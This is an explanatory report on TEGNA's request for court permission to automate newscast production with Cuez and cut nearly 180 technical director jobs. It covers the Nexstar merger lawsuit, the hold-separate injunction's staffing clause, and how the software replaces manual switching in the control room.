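# TEGNA's request to automate newscast production and cut nearly 180 technical director jobs

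## The request, the companies and the lawsuit behind it

TEGNA, which owns 64 local television stations in the United States, is asking a federal judge in California for permission to keep installing Cuez, a system that automates newscast production. The plan would eliminate nearly 180 technical director jobs and create some positions in content production, according to Editor and Publisher's *TEGNA seeks court permission for automation rollout and nearly 180 job cuts*, a December 2, 2026 summary of reporting by the trade site The Desk. Technical directors operate the control room's video switcher, which puts each camera, clip and graphic on air. TEGNA needs permission because Chief District Judge Troy L. Nunley has ordered it to keep its staffing at its earlier level until the trial in a lawsuit over its sale. Nexstar Media Group, the country's largest owner of local stations, bought TEGNA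 in March 2026, and a group of states and the pay-TV company DirecTV are suing to undo the purchase. Nunley has also ordered Nexstar to leave TEGNA independent until the trial.

### The two companies

Nexstar and TEGNA both own mostly network affiliates, which are local stations that carry a national network's programs under contract and add their own local news. The networks that matter in this case are ABC, CBS, FOX and NBC, which the industry calls the Big Four. Their affiliates carry live sports, national news and primetime shows, and usually draw the largest audiences in their area.

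Broadcasters and regulators divide the country into local television markets, each covering a city or region and the surrounding area. TEGNA's 64 stations are in 51 of them. Before the merger, TEGNA was the second-largest owner of English-language stations, and no company owned more Big Four affiliates in the 25 largest markets.

Nexstar was bigger still. The district court put it at 164 stations, but other counts are higher because they include partner stations, which belong to another company and work with Nexstar under contract. In the California Department of Justice's *Answering Brief of State Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026), filed in June, the states suing Nexstar say it has more than 200 "owned or partner stations" in over 100 markets.

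Station totals for the merged company also vary. The court's two figures add up to 228, Axios' *Judge orders Nexstar-Tegna to pause merger* gives more than 259, and the states give 265. Axios and the states both put the company's reach at about 80 percent of US households. Reach here means the share of households in areas where the company has a station, whether or not they watch it.

### From the announcement to the restraining order

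Nexstar announced in August 2025 that it had agreed to buy TEGNA for $6.2 billion. The deal needed antitrust clearance from the Justice Department and approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to transfer TEGNA's broadcast licenses. On October 30 the Justice Department sent both companies a "second request", a compulsory demand for documents and data. The FCC opened its review on December 1.

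An FCC rule bars any company from owning stations that together reach more than 39 percent of US television households. The merged company would reach about twice that share, so Nexstar asked the agency to waive the rule. Nexstar had reason to expect a favorable response. Its chief executive, Perry Sook, told investors in December 2025 that the company would not have been considering the deal under a different president. In February 2026 President Trump publicly urged regulators to approve the deal, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said he supported it.

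Several states were investigating the merger themselves. On March 10 and 11, 2026, California asked the two companies to promise not to close the deal until it had finished investigating, and got no substantive reply. Nexstar had told investors two weeks earlier that the deal would probably close by the second half of the year, so there still seemed to be time. On March 18, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, North Carolina, Oregon and Virginia sued in the federal court for the Eastern District of California. DirecTV filed its own suit there the same day. Axios described the timing as an attempt to get ahead of any federal approval.

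The plaintiffs sued one day before regulators cleared the deal. On March 19 the Justice Department announced it had closed its investigation, and the FCC's Media Bureau, a staff office, approved the license transfers and waived the 39 percent cap without a vote of the full commission. Minutes after the bureau's approval, Nexstar announced it had completed the purchase. Opponents say Congress set the cap and only Congress can lift it. The FCC (2026) defended the waivers as reasonable in an appeals court brief a week after the approval.

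The plaintiffs had sued to stop Nexstar from buying TEGNA, but by the next afternoon Nexstar owned the company. When the states gave notice that they would seek an emergency order, Nexstar replied that the relief in their complaint was "no longer available". The Desk (2026) reported that many of TEGNA's executives and officers lost their jobs after the deal closed.

On March 20 the states and DirecTV each asked Judge Nunley for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides properly. They wanted Nexstar to stop combining the two businesses and to keep TEGNA's assets separate from its own. Nunley granted DirecTV's motion on March 27. Four days later he joined the two lawsuits into one case and scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting order.

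### What the plaintiffs argue

The suit rests on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law. Section 7 bars a company from buying another if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" in any line of commerce. Because of the word "may", plaintiffs can win by showing that harm is likely, before any price has gone up.

Viewers mostly don't see the competition at issue here. Cable and satellite distributors such as Comcast, DirecTV and DISH want the Big Four affiliates in the packages they sell. To carry a station, they need its owner's permission, for which they pay a monthly retransmission consent fee for each subscriber. The owner and the distributor renegotiate every few years, normally in one contract for all the owner's stations in the distributor's territory. If they cannot agree, the owner can impose a blackout, and the distributor's customers lose the stations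 until the two sides settle.

The states argue that a blackout hurts the distributor more than the station's owner. A subscriber who misses a football game may switch to a rival distributor. The rival still pays the owner, so the owner keeps the viewer and the fee while the first distributor loses a customer. The owner's leverage depends on how many popular stations it can withdraw at once.

Portland, Oregon, shows how a merger would add to that pressure. Nexstar owns KOIN there and TEGNA owns KGW, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Asks Court to Step in*. While the stations have separate owners, a distributor that can't agree on terms with Nexstar loses KOIN but can still offer KGW. If Nexstar controls both, it can threaten to pull both, and the distributor has a much stronger reason to pay what Nexstar asks. Portland is one of 31 overlap markets, where Nexstar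 and TEGNA each own an affiliate of a Big Four network. After the merger, Nexstar would own at least two such affiliates in each of these markets, and three in some.

The states say the merger would cause harm well beyond those 31 markets. A station group generally charges a distributor the same price per subscriber for all of its Big Four stations. If Nexstar used its stronger position in Portland and the other overlap markets to win a higher price, the distributor would pay that price in every market where it carries a Nexstar affiliate. Distributors pass much of the cost on to their customers, so households would pay more even in cities where the merger did not change who owns the local stations.

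The states' evidence on prices suggests that the big station groups have been able to raise fees in a shrinking market, which one would not expect if distributors could easily do without them. Retransmission consent fees doubled between 2019 and 2025, while station groups were growing larger, and Nexstar's average fee is the highest of any group's. Sook told investors in December 2025 that Nexstar's fee increases had historically more than made up for the loss of pay-TV subscribers, and that this would probably continue. This doesn't prove that mergers caused the increases, since rising programming costs would also push fees up.

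The plaintiffs' second alleged harm is to local news. Stations in the same city compete for viewers partly through their newscasts, by hiring better journalists and breaking more stories. KOIN and KGW have long run separate newsrooms, and a common owner could save money by merging them. The states say that where Nexstar owns several stations in a market, it has closed newsrooms, cut jobs, put one staff in charge of formerly independent operations and shown essentially the same local news on more than one channel. They also cite a "Consolidation Playbook" that Nexstar has publicly promoted.

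A Nexstar spokesperson said in July 2026 that the lawsuit was "rooted in an outdated view of the media space" and spent taxpayers' money to protect DirecTV, which private equity investors own. In the appeals court filing covered by TheWrap's *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*, the company argued that the merger could reduce competition in, at most, the 31 overlap markets, while the injunction had frozen integration across the entire company.

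The first of these objections is hard to reconcile with what Nexstar has told shareholders. The states quote a 2025 investor statement in which Nexstar called broadcast television "the gold standard" for sports and news, and a later presentation predicting that the future of television would favor broadcasters. Companies tend to describe their prospects favorably to investors, so these statements should carry somewhat less weight. The second objection depends on how the contracts are priced. If a group charges one price across all its Big Four stations, a count of the overlapping markets understates how many households the merger would affect.

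### The orders that keep TEGNA separate

Antitrust cases take a long time to reach trial, and a merged company can change a lot in the meantime. Judges can therefore issue a preliminary injunction, an order that holds matters in place until the trial. To get one, plaintiffs must persuade the judge that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. The judge can still rule the other way after hearing all the evidence. Nunley decided that the states and DirecTV had met the test and issued the injunction on April 17, 2026. It replaced the restraining order four days later.

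This injunction is also a hold-separate order, which requires the buyer to keep the acquired company independent. If the plaintiffs win, the court could order Nexstar to sell TEGNA, but a sale would restore the lost competition only if TEGNA could still operate on its own. If Nexstar had already merged the newsrooms, dismissed the managers and combined the contracts with its own, little would be left to sell except licenses and equipment. Such an order therefore has to cover everyday matters that courts normally leave to executives, and Nunley's includes a clause on staffing.

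In its press releases, TEGNA describes itself as "a wholly owned subsidiary" of Nexstar that operates independently of it under the court's order. Nexstar may not run TEGNA, and TEGNA's managers answer to the court on questions that other broadcasters settle internally, which now include the use of Cuez. Some TEGNA stations were already using the software by the summer. FTVLive's *The Tegna Way* (2026), a July post on a site that follows the television news business, pointed to a producer at KENS in San Antonio who was using it to direct newscasts as well as produce them.

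Since the spring, a bipartisan coalition of 13 attorneys general has accused both companies of apparently violating the hold-separate order and asked the court to clarify its terms, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Jones Alleges Nexstar/Tegna are Violating Court Order*. Nexstar has appealed. The ban on integrating the companies was still in force in mid-November, when Editor and Publisher's *Nexstar fights to salvage media merger with TEGNA* appeared. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Notice and Motion for Clarification of Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) gives the trial date as July 6, 2027, about seven months after news of TEGNA's request came out.

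## Cuez in the control room: what it takes over from a technical director

FTVLive found the KENS producer's post about the job on Instagram. San Antonio is the country's 31st-largest television market, and FTVLive wrote that stations in smaller markets had used Cuez first. Directing a newscast without automation takes a small crew. Cuez takes over work from several crew members, especially the technical director.

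### A control room without automation

Every newscast follows a rundown, an ordered list of its items with the script, timing and technical cues for each. The producer builds the rundown by choosing the stories and setting their order and length, and also writes much of the script. Once the show is on air, the producer keeps it on time, which can mean cutting a story while the anchor is reading the one before it.

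The director turns the rundown into pictures and sound, telling the crew over a headset what is coming and when to act. The technical director operates the video switcher, a panel with one row of buttons for the picture on air and another for the next one. An audio operator handles the microphones and the sound on the clips, and a graphics operator loads captions and maps. Larger crews also have people to play the clips, run the teleprompter and move the cameras.

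A cut from the anchor to a video clip takes about five seconds of coordinated work. The director warns the crew that the clip is next, and the technical director brings it up on the preview monitor to check that it is the right one. As the anchor finishes the introduction, the director calls for the clip, the playback operator starts it, the technical director presses the button that puts it on air, and the audio operator switches from the anchor's microphone to the clip's sound. If one of them is half a second late, viewers see a frozen picture or hear the anchor shuffling papers. The producer is usually watching the clock during the cut or talking to the next reporter through an earpiece.

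The technical director checks pictures as well as switching them. Looking at the preview monitor before every cut gives the director a second or two to notice a wrong clip or a camera that is still moving.

At many local stations, one person both directs and switches. TEGNA's *Broadcast Director*, a job posting for WGRZ in Buffalo, describes a director who runs daily newscasts using production automation and manual switching. Some reports on TEGNA's cuts use the term "directors" and others "technical directors", probably often for the same jobs.

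### Automation before Cuez

Production automation is software that triggers the cues in a rundown, so one person can do work that several did by hand. American stations used it long before Cuez, with systems such as Ross OverDrive, Grass Valley Ignite and Sony ELC. In *Behind The Scenes*, Macek (2025) describes how they work in the control room of WKYC, TEGNA's station in Cleveland, where he is a senior director. Each story in the rundown carries codes for its camera shots, sound levels, graphics and clips. The director checks the codes before the show, and one button press on air can switch cameras, add a caption and start a video.

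TEGNA also relied on such systems. It advertised for an experienced newscast director at KPNX in Phoenix to code and switch local programs with Sony ELC. So at least some of the company's technical directors have been working with automation for a while, and TEGNA may already have made much of the saving from merging the audio, graphics and playback jobs. The bigger change at those stations is that the producer would now operate the controls.

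Stations can also give the technical director's job to a producer with older automation systems. In *Let Producers Produce*, a commentary on his blog about WKYC, Macek (2025) writes that dedicated directors and technical directors are becoming rare in many markets because managers assume a producer can run anything that a station can automate. He names OverDrive, Ignite and ELC as the systems behind this shift and doesn't mention Cuez. Managers decide who runs the controls whichever system they buy, but software that is easier to learn makes them more tempted to choose a producer.

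### From the rundown to the switcher

Cuez comes from the company TinkerList. SVG Europe's *Tinkerlist launches Cuez rundown and script platform for live broadcasting* describes the original product as a shared script and rundown with automated cueing and prompting, for live shows, esports and everyday production. TinkerList later added the Automator, the part that matters most to technical directors. The trade organization IBC reported that the Automator could automate graphics, clips, captions, audio and remote-controlled cameras.

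The broadcast news site 4RFV lists three main parts of the current product. Reporters and producers plan and write stories in Storydesk. Rundown holds the running order and scripts, which the whole team can edit in a web browser. The Automator connects the rundown to the studio's equipment and, according to Cuez's help pages, runs as an app on an ordinary Windows or Mac computer.

The station keeps its switcher, but the Automator sends it commands over the network, and the switcher responds as if someone had pressed a button on its panel. According to Cuez's *Automator Lexicon*, the Automator can control more than 30 devices, including Grass Valley switchers, Calrec audio consoles, Vizrt and Chyron graphics systems, and robotic cameras.

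Each item in a Cuez rundown is made up of blocks, such as a clip, a caption or a piece of audio. Someone at the station has to decide in advance which commands go with each block, and Cuez's *How can I configure automation actions for a Block (or Item)* explains the choices. "On Cue" commands run when the operator clicks on the block. "Steps" are extra buttons beside it, for instance to play and pause a clip. "Timecode" commands run when a clip reaches a set point. A "Next" command uses information about the following block, so that a studio monitor can show the host which clip is coming up. "Blur" commands run when the operator moves on, and can clear leftover captions from the screen. Any of these can depend on a condition, in the form "if this is true, do that, otherwise do something else".

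The same help page gives an example using vMix, a program that turns a computer into a video switcher. When the operator clicks on a clip, the Automator empties the playlist in vMix. It adds the new clip 40 milliseconds after the click, cuts to it at 300 milliseconds and starts playing it at 310. The delays give each command time to finish. The Automator can also alternate between two clip players, loading the next video in one while the other is on air.

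Captions show both the benefit and the risk of linking everything to the rundown. According to Cuez's *vMix and the Automator*, a caption block has text fields for a title and subtitle, such as a person's name and job. Once a producer fills them in, a graphics operator doesn't need to retype the name. But if the producer misspells it, the error can go straight to air because nobody else has to handle the caption.

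An operator still moves the show from one block to the next with a mouse, a keyboard key or a small panel of programmable buttons, though a timecode rule can also do this automatically. At KENS, the operator was the producer. Cord Cutters News' *Computers Are Replacing News Staff at Local ABC, CBS, FOX, & NBC* describes an even smaller setup at KNOP in North Platte, Nebraska, where Gray Media, another large station owner, tested Cuez with a single anchor or operator running the cameras, graphics and sound. The article links Gray to big-city stations the company doesn't own, so its other details may be unreliable.

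### One story, done both ways

The table below follows an invented story about a warehouse fire. The Cuez column is based on functions described in the company's help pages, but each station sets up its own commands, so the details may differ at KENS.

| Moment in the story | By hand | With Cuez |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor begins on camera 1 | The director calls the shot, the technical director cuts to camera 1 and the audio operator opens the anchor's microphone | The producer clicks the camera item, which makes the cut and opens the microphone |
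| A caption gives the location | The graphics operator loads the caption; the technical director adds it to the picture and later removes it | The producer clicks one button to show the caption and another to remove it |
| A 30-second clip shows the fire | The playback operator starts the clip, the technical director cuts to it and the audio operator switches to its sound | The producer clicks the clip, and the Automator loads it, cuts to it and plays it |
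| The anchor introduces a reporter | The director counts down the end of the clip, the technical director cuts to camera 1 and the audio operator reopens the microphone | A timecode rule does both a tenth of a second before the clip ends |
| The reporter speaks live from the scene | The technical director checks the incoming picture and cuts to it; the audio operator brings up the reporter's sound | The producer checks the incoming picture and clicks the live item |
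| The show returns to the studio | The technical director cuts to a wide shot and the audio operator switches microphones | The producer clicks the next camera item, and a Blur rule clears any caption left on screen |

With Cuez, the whole sequence takes six clicks. A station could use fewer by having the caption appear and disappear on a timer. If everything goes to plan, the result may look tidier than the manual version, since the picture and sound change together and nobody can mishear a call on the headset. Macek, who has reason to defend directors, agrees that automation makes newscasts more consistent.

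The producer takes on the technical director's decisions as well as the clicks. They have to judge whether the anchor has finished a sentence, whether the camera has settled, whether the reporter's picture is good enough to use and how long viewers need to read a caption. During the half-minute clip in the middle of the story, the producer used to be free to talk to the reporter or shorten a later script. Now they have to spend some of that time checking the next shot.

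Part of the extra work comes before the show. If a clip block has the wrong command attached, the Automator will carry it out. At WKYC, the director reviews the coded rundown before air and discusses the difficult transitions with the producer. If a station eliminates the director, the producer has to check their own rundown, and people are worse at spotting their own mistakes than other people's.

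### When a live shot fails or the order changes

If the anchor introduces the reporter at the fire and no picture arrives, the director has seconds to drop the live shot, bring up a backup story or graphic, find a new camera shot for the anchors and tell the producer to adjust the rundown, according to Macek. In a crewed control room, the producer can phone the reporter while the director does this, but a producer working alone has to do these tasks one at a time while the anchors fill the gap.

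Cuez can help in the first few seconds after a live shot is lost. Its help pages describe "CuezDeck" buttons, which sit at the top of the Automator screen and run a set of actions at any point in the show. A station could build one that cuts to the anchors, opens their microphones, mutes the reporter and clears the captions. One click might well be faster than four people reacting to a shouted instruction. The producer would still have to find out whether the signal is coming back and choose what to run in the meantime.

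Automation has an advantage in breaking news. Because the commands belong to the blocks, a story's cues move with it when a producer drags it to a new place in the rundown, and everyone working in the rundown sees the new order immediately. In a manual control room, the producer has to tell the director, who has to tell everyone else, and one person following the old order can put the wrong thing on air.

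A story that wasn't in the rundown is harder to handle. The producer has to create its blocks during the show and, if no template fits, set up the commands too. Rules written for the old order can also cause mistakes. A clip with a timecode rule that ends on camera 1 will cut there even if the anchor has walked to the weather wall, unless someone has changed the rule or added a condition for that case.

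Sometimes it is quickest to ignore the automation and switch by hand. Macek writes that directors need to know where manual overrides may be necessary, whichever system they use. A station can keep its switcher panel as a backup, but without technical directors it may have few people left who can use it under pressure.

### Which parts of Cuez use AI

In the worked example, a person at the station programs all the commands, delays and conditions in advance, and the same click under the same conditions always produces the same result. The Automator's help pages describe rules of this kind, but no AI model that decides what to put on air.

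TinkerList does sell AI features in the part of Cuez that journalists use to plan and write. TinkerList's *enhance live productions with Cuez* mentions AI only for Storiez, the company's newsroom tool, which helps adapt a story for different media channels. Broadcast Now's *Storiez allows production to be pre-planned and then run* adds that the tool can generate headlines by linking to generative AI services. Broadcast Beat describes similar features in Storydesk. These features could change the work of writers and web editors, but they have little to do with operating a switcher.

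The line may not stay this clear. Broadcast Beat also says that customers can connect their own AI tools to "the entire chain", which would presumably include the rundown and the Automator. An AI agent with that access could, in principle, rearrange a show or prepare its cues. Nothing in the reporting on TEGNA indicates that its stations use Cuez this way.

Macek calls Cuez's sequencing "AI-enhanced" without explaining what the AI does, and Cord Cutters News moves from Gray's use of the Automator to a general passage about AI in newsrooms. Editor and Publisher's description of the TEGNA plan as automation fits the documentation better, and the system could replace a technical director without using AI.

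### TEGNA's rollout since 2024

TEGNA began replacing directors before Nexstar bought it. In November 2024, nine months before the two companies announced their deal, FTVLive's *Producers Will Punch the Shows at Tegna Stations* (2024) reported that TEGNA had cut directors in Sacramento, Spokane, Memphis, Huntsville and Louisville. "Punching" a show means operating its switcher. The site's sources said these markets would be the first to use a new cloud-based system run by producers, and FTVLive expected other stations to follow.

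The article doesn't name the system. Cuez is a likely candidate, since its rundown is cloud-based and a TEGNA producer was later using it as the article describes. The timing fits less well, because Sacramento is a larger market than San Antonio, yet FTVLive wrote in 2026 that Cuez was only then moving up from smaller markets. Either Sacramento got the software later than planned or FTVLive slightly oversimplified the rollout.

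TEGNA also kept hiring directors. A list of vacancies that Macek posted on his blog in December 2025, more than a year after the first cuts, includes broadcast director jobs at TEGNA stations in St. Louis, Buffalo, Beaumont and Midland-Odessa. The company evidently still needed people in control rooms in both large and small markets.

The next known date comes from an unnamed employee at WBIR, TEGNA's station in Knoxville, Tennessee. According to FTVLive's *Tegna's Boss Comes to Town* (2026), published in October, the employee said that Patrick Paolini, TEGNA's chief executive, told staff Cuez was on track to arrive by the end of the first quarter of 2027. The employee said Paolini took the statement back at a meeting later that day, and suspected he was trying to stop people from leaving. This is one person's account, but it fits with TEGNA's request to the court, about six weeks later,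 to continue the rollout.

TEGNA isn't the only broadcaster looking at newscast automation. Gray's test in Nebraska is another example, and *Scripps begins new round of layoffs impacting technical, news production roles* (Keys, 2026) reported that sources connected job cuts at Scripps to a push for automated newscasts.

### Cost, workload and mistakes on air

A Cuez partner and a critic of TEGNA's plan both expect the software to save money. In Broadcasting Alliance's *HVS Partners with Cuez to Modernize Newsroom and Rundown Workflows*, the president of HVS, a US company that has partnered with Cuez, says the software makes it more cost-effective to modernize a control room without losing reliability. FTVLive, which is hostile to the change, also expects TEGNA to save money but doubts that viewers will get a better newscast. Neither gives a figure. An estimate would have to subtract the cost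 of the software, training and any new jobs from the salaries saved.

The better argument for the system is that a station could spend those savings on people who report or edit. Local stations now have to fill streaming channels, websites and social media as well as their newscasts. TEGNA's plan includes some new content production jobs, but possibly fewer than it cuts, and a skilled switcher operator may not want to become a writer or be good at it.

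Macek objects that a producer who has to watch a robotic camera and check the font on a caption has less attention left for the script, the order of stories and the news still coming in. He says the extra duties are burning producers out and driving some from the business. Macek is a director defending directors' work, and he offers professional experience rather than data. He wants automation to handle repetitive tasks, not a return to the old crews, but he also wants a trained operator in the control room so the producer can concentrate on the news.

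His proposal would save less, because the station would still pay one technical person per newscast. TEGNA plans to spend the money on content staff instead. Whether they make up for the missing technical director depends on what they do. If they write scripts and edit clips that the producer used to handle, the producer can go into the control room better prepared. But they can't help much when a live shot fails during the newscast unless the station puts one of them in the room.

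Nobody in this debate has offered a count of on-air errors before and after a station switched to Cuez. TEGNA could produce one, because the Automator logs which commands ran, in what order and how long each took, and the company has had stations with and without technical directors at the same time. Someone would also have to watch the newscasts, because the log would record a perfectly executed cut to the wrong camera as a success.

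## The April 2026 injunction and the first refusal to allow staff cuts

TEGNA first sought Nunley's permission to cut jobs in April 2026, nearly eight months before its plan to cut technical directors became public. He refused in footnote 26 of the preliminary injunction because TEGNA and Nexstar had given him too little evidence about the cuts. The same order contains the staffing clause that TEGNA now needs him to relax.

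### How the judge applied the four-part test

The four conditions for a preliminary injunction come from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision. Nunley thought the plaintiffs would probably win at trial because the merger would leave so little competition in the overlap markets. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the order, he looked at each local market separately and counted only the licenses that let distributors carry Big Four stations. The merged company would have more than 30 percent of that business in each of the 31 overlap markets and more than half in 16.

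Nunley also relied on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's market share. Suppose four companies each own one Big Four station in a city and have 25 percent of the market. The index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two of them merge, it becomes 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750, an increase of 1,250. In the real overlap markets, the index after the merger would range from 3,361 to 7,422, up by between 413 and 3,433. Under the federal government's 2023 merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Even the smallest increase was about four times the 100-point threshold.

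The companies then had to rebut that presumption. They argued that a distributor has to carry every Big Four station in a market, so stations such as KOIN and KGW in Portland would be more like parts of one product than rivals. Judge Nunley replied that they had offered no evidence that distributors must carry all four. The companies also argued that DirecTV could get the programs directly from the networks, but he found that it had no reasonable alternative to the local stations.

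Nexstar's lawyer, Alexander Okuliar, told the judge that the company had no incentive to black out its stations because it loses subscription fees and advertising during blackouts. But according to The Desk's *Federal judge delays order on injunction in Nexstar-TEGNA merger lawsuit* (2026), DirecTV customers in dozens of cities lost Nexstar's stations for two months in 2023.

Nexstar argued that the merger would serve the public interest by allowing it to invest more in local journalism. It had promised the FCC that it would do so, sell six stations, and extend its existing contracts with distributors at current rates. Nunley held that these promises had no bearing on whether the merger broke antitrust law. He added that the companies hadn't adequately explained why the injunction would prevent them from spending more on news. He also found that the balance of hardships favored the plaintiffs,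 although Nexstar said a delay could cost it $150 million.

### Newsroom layoffs and the sale of TEGNA

The remaining condition, irreparable harm, is the most relevant to TEGNA's staff. Harm is irreparable if a court can't remedy it after the trial. Appeals courts treat a loss of competition as irreparable, so Nunley's view that the merger would probably reduce competition largely established this condition. He also made a more specific finding about what would happen if Nexstar kept combining the two companies.

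In the March 27 restraining order, the judge wrote that Nexstar's plans would make TEGNA's stations harder to sell, eliminate competition and "result in newsroom layoffs and shutdowns". He repeated the concern about a sale in the April 17 order, noting that the companies admitted they would integrate TEGNA immediately if he let them.

The two sides had argued about layoffs at the hearing on April 7. DirecTV's lawyer, Glenn Pomerantz, cited KXTV, TEGNA's station in Sacramento, which had won an award for reporting on a charter school that misused public funds. He said investigative reporters at a city's four main stations compete for such stories, and that two of the stations stop competing when their newsrooms merge. Without an injunction, he told the judge, the companies "will fire a lot of news employees".

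Okuliar replied that Nexstar's stations had won more than 530 journalism awards the previous year. He said its two stations in Oklahoma City share a studio and still won a Walter Cronkite Award for a report on a local immigration arrest. He argued that sharing resources was more efficient and left room for more journalism. Laura Antonini, a lawyer for California, cited a University of Delaware study that found less public service journalism at stations with a common owner.

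Okuliar's examples show that a shared operation can do good work, but not how much reporting a city loses when it has one fewer newsroom. Nexstar's recent layoffs didn't help his case either. A week before regulators approved the purchase, the company laid off dozens of journalists at its large stations in Los Angeles and Chicago and at one it operates in New York. Those layoffs came before Nexstar owned TEGNA, so they are little evidence of what happens when newsrooms merge, but they showed that Nexstar was willing to cut news staff at its biggest stations.

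Nunley sided with the plaintiffs. He cited academic research and Nexstar's record in cities where it already owned several stations, and found that economies of scale lead companies to combine newsrooms, which lowers the quality of local journalism. Nexstar presented lower costs as a benefit of the merger, but the judge thought some of those savings would harm viewers.

Nexstar had already committed to combining the two companies' accounting and information technology departments. Pomerantz also warned that if it did so before the trial and the plaintiffs then won, TEGNA would come out of the merger without systems of its own, and its largest competitor would have seen its confidential information. Nunley agreed that such integration would make it harder to sell TEGNA as a business able to compete.

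### Why a hold-separate order covers staffing

The order is meant to keep TEGNA fit to be sold as a working company. The federal appeals court for California and other western states treats a business's ability to survive on its own as a primary concern when it judges such a sale. In the states' appeal brief, the California Department of Justice quoted a 2017 decision blocking the health insurer Aetna's purchase of a rival. The court in that case said that selling an existing business is more likely to preserve competition because the business already has the personnel, customer lists, information systems and management it needs.

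Staff are therefore part of what the court may later order Nexstar to sell. A buyer of TEGNA would need journalists, salespeople, and production staff who could put a newscast on air on the first evening. If the production staff had left, the buyer would have to recruit and train replacements while competing with Nexstar's stations in the same cities.

Staff can also leave before anyone dismisses them. The brief cites *Gulf & Western v. Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Company*, a 1973 case in which an appeals court upheld an injunction blocking an entire takeover even though the companies competed only around New York. One of the trial judge's reasons was that morale at the target company had dropped sharply at the mere suggestion of a takeover.

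The companies tried to limit the order to the 31 TEGNA stations in the overlap markets. According to the states, they proposed this to the plaintiffs the afternoon before the hearing and to the judge the next morning, in a single sentence. Nunley rejected the proposal in another footnote because failing to keep TEGNA independent would put any later sale at risk. The staffing clause therefore protects jobs at all of TEGNA's stations, including those in cities where Nexstar owned no stations before the merger.

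The need to preserve a company that someone could buy also explains why the clause isn't limited to journalists, since a working television company needs its technical crews too. If Nunley had been worried only about the quality of local news, he could have protected just the reporters and editors in the 31 markets.

This reasoning is stronger against cuts that Nexstar would impose than against cuts that TEGNA would have made without a merger. TEGNA was already replacing directors in 2024, and an independent TEGNA might well have employed fewer people in 2026 than in 2025. An order that holds staffing at the 2025 level could therefore keep TEGNA's workforce somewhat larger than it would otherwise have been, and leave the company with higher costs than competitors that are free to automate.

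But a judge would find it hard to separate the two kinds of cuts. TEGNA's managers know that Nexstar may end up running their company, so they could propose cuts that Nexstar wants without being asked. A fixed staffing level means the court doesn't have to investigate the motive for every layoff. It also keeps more options open, because a future owner can still cut jobs after the trial but may not be able to rehire crew members who have taken other work.

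### The three paragraphs that govern TEGNA's staff

The day after the hearing, the plaintiffs gave Nunley a draft of the order they wanted, the California Attorney General's *[Proposed] Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The terms of his final order follow the draft closely, although the paragraph numbers differ. Paragraphs 2, 4 and 8 of the final order matter most for automation.

Paragraph 2 requires Nexstar to let TEGNA operate as a separate business with its own managers, who may not report to Nexstar's. They must run TEGNA in the ordinary course, in line with its practices before the deal closed. "Ordinary course" is a common phrase in merger agreements for decisions a company makes routinely, such as renewing contracts, filling vacancies and replacing old equipment. The phrase doesn't settle whether TEGNA may automate its control rooms. A broadcaster might install new production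 software in any year, but eliminating nearly 180 jobs across the company is less routine.

Paragraph 4 of the injunction leaves TEGNA's own people in control of its operations, programming, advertising sales and personnel. Nexstar may not hire, dismiss or transfer anyone at TEGNA, or change the terms of their employment. These restrictions apply only to Nexstar, so if the order had contained no other protection for jobs, TEGNA's managers could have cut as many as they liked, provided they made the decision independently of Nexstar.

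Paragraph 8, the staffing clause, closes that gap because it applies to the "Defendants", both TEGNA and Nexstar. They must use "all reasonable efforts" to maintain the stations' "operations, staffing, promotional, advertising, sales, technical assistance, marketing, and merchandising support". The required level is the 2025 level or the level approved for 2026, whichever is higher.

Because paragraph 8 includes the words "whichever is higher," TEGNA can't satisfy it just by proving that it planned a cut before Nexstar bought it. It needs the judge to make an exception. For example, if a station had 100 employees in 2025 and TEGNA decided before the merger to reduce the number to 95 in 2026, the clause would still require 100. If TEGNA had instead approved an increase to 105, the clause would require 105.

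Nunley made one change to the clause. The draft referred to "previously approved levels for 2026" without saying when TEGNA had to have approved them. He required that the approval predate the merger, when TEGNA was still an independent company. Nexstar had controlled TEGNA for eight days before the restraining order, and under the draft it might have argued that a smaller budget from those days should count.

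The clause requires only "all reasonable efforts", so TEGNA wouldn't necessarily violate the order if a technical director resigned and it couldn't find a replacement. Deliberately eliminating the position would be much harder to justify under that wording. The clause also doesn't define a staffing "level", which could mean the number of employees, the hours they work or the money TEGNA spends on them. By some of these measures, TEGNA could cut one kind of job, add another and claim to have kept its staffing level.

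"Staffing" and "operations" cover technical directors more clearly than "technical assistance" does. "Technical assistance" could refer to control-room crews, but because it is listed with marketing and merchandising, it could also mean more general support for the stations.

The plaintiffs' draft also listed seven exceptions that let Nexstar do things such as pay debts, authorize routine payments and prepare the financial reports required of a public company, but none covered job cuts. Nunley's order lasts until final judgment, and the trial is due to begin in July 2027, so the 2025 staffing level could still apply in the second half of 2027.

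### The request to go ahead with earlier cuts

The dispute over staffing began soon after the restraining order. On March 31, Nexstar and TEGNA told Nunley that they couldn't comply with parts of it because they couldn't reverse steps they had taken at closing. They said the order was causing "immediate operational harm" and a "governance vacuum" at TEGNA. TV Technology's *Nexstar Says Pausing Tegna Merger Creates ‘Impossible’ Challenges* lists the subjects on which they wanted changes, including "Employee Compensation and Workforce Decisions".

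Nunley told the two sides to discuss the proposals and report back on what they could agree on. The plaintiffs accepted many but not all of the changes. Nunley spent more than an hour of the April 7 hearing on the remaining disagreements. When the discussion turned to TEGNA's staffing, he allowed the companies to file more evidence after the hearing.

By April 9, Nexstar and TEGNA had asked that any injunction leave TEGNA free to make cost cuts it had planned before signing the merger agreement, according to MLex's *Nexstar, Tegna urge court to allow cost-saving measures planned before merger* (2026). They argued that "TEGNA formulated and decided to pursue these initiatives as a stand-alone entity".

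This argument was reasonable in principle. The injunction was meant to keep TEGNA as it would have been without Nexstar, and a company can cut costs and still be independent. If TEGNA had decided on the cuts before it agreed to the sale in August 2025, the merger couldn't easily have caused them. The companies therefore had to show what TEGNA had decided and when.

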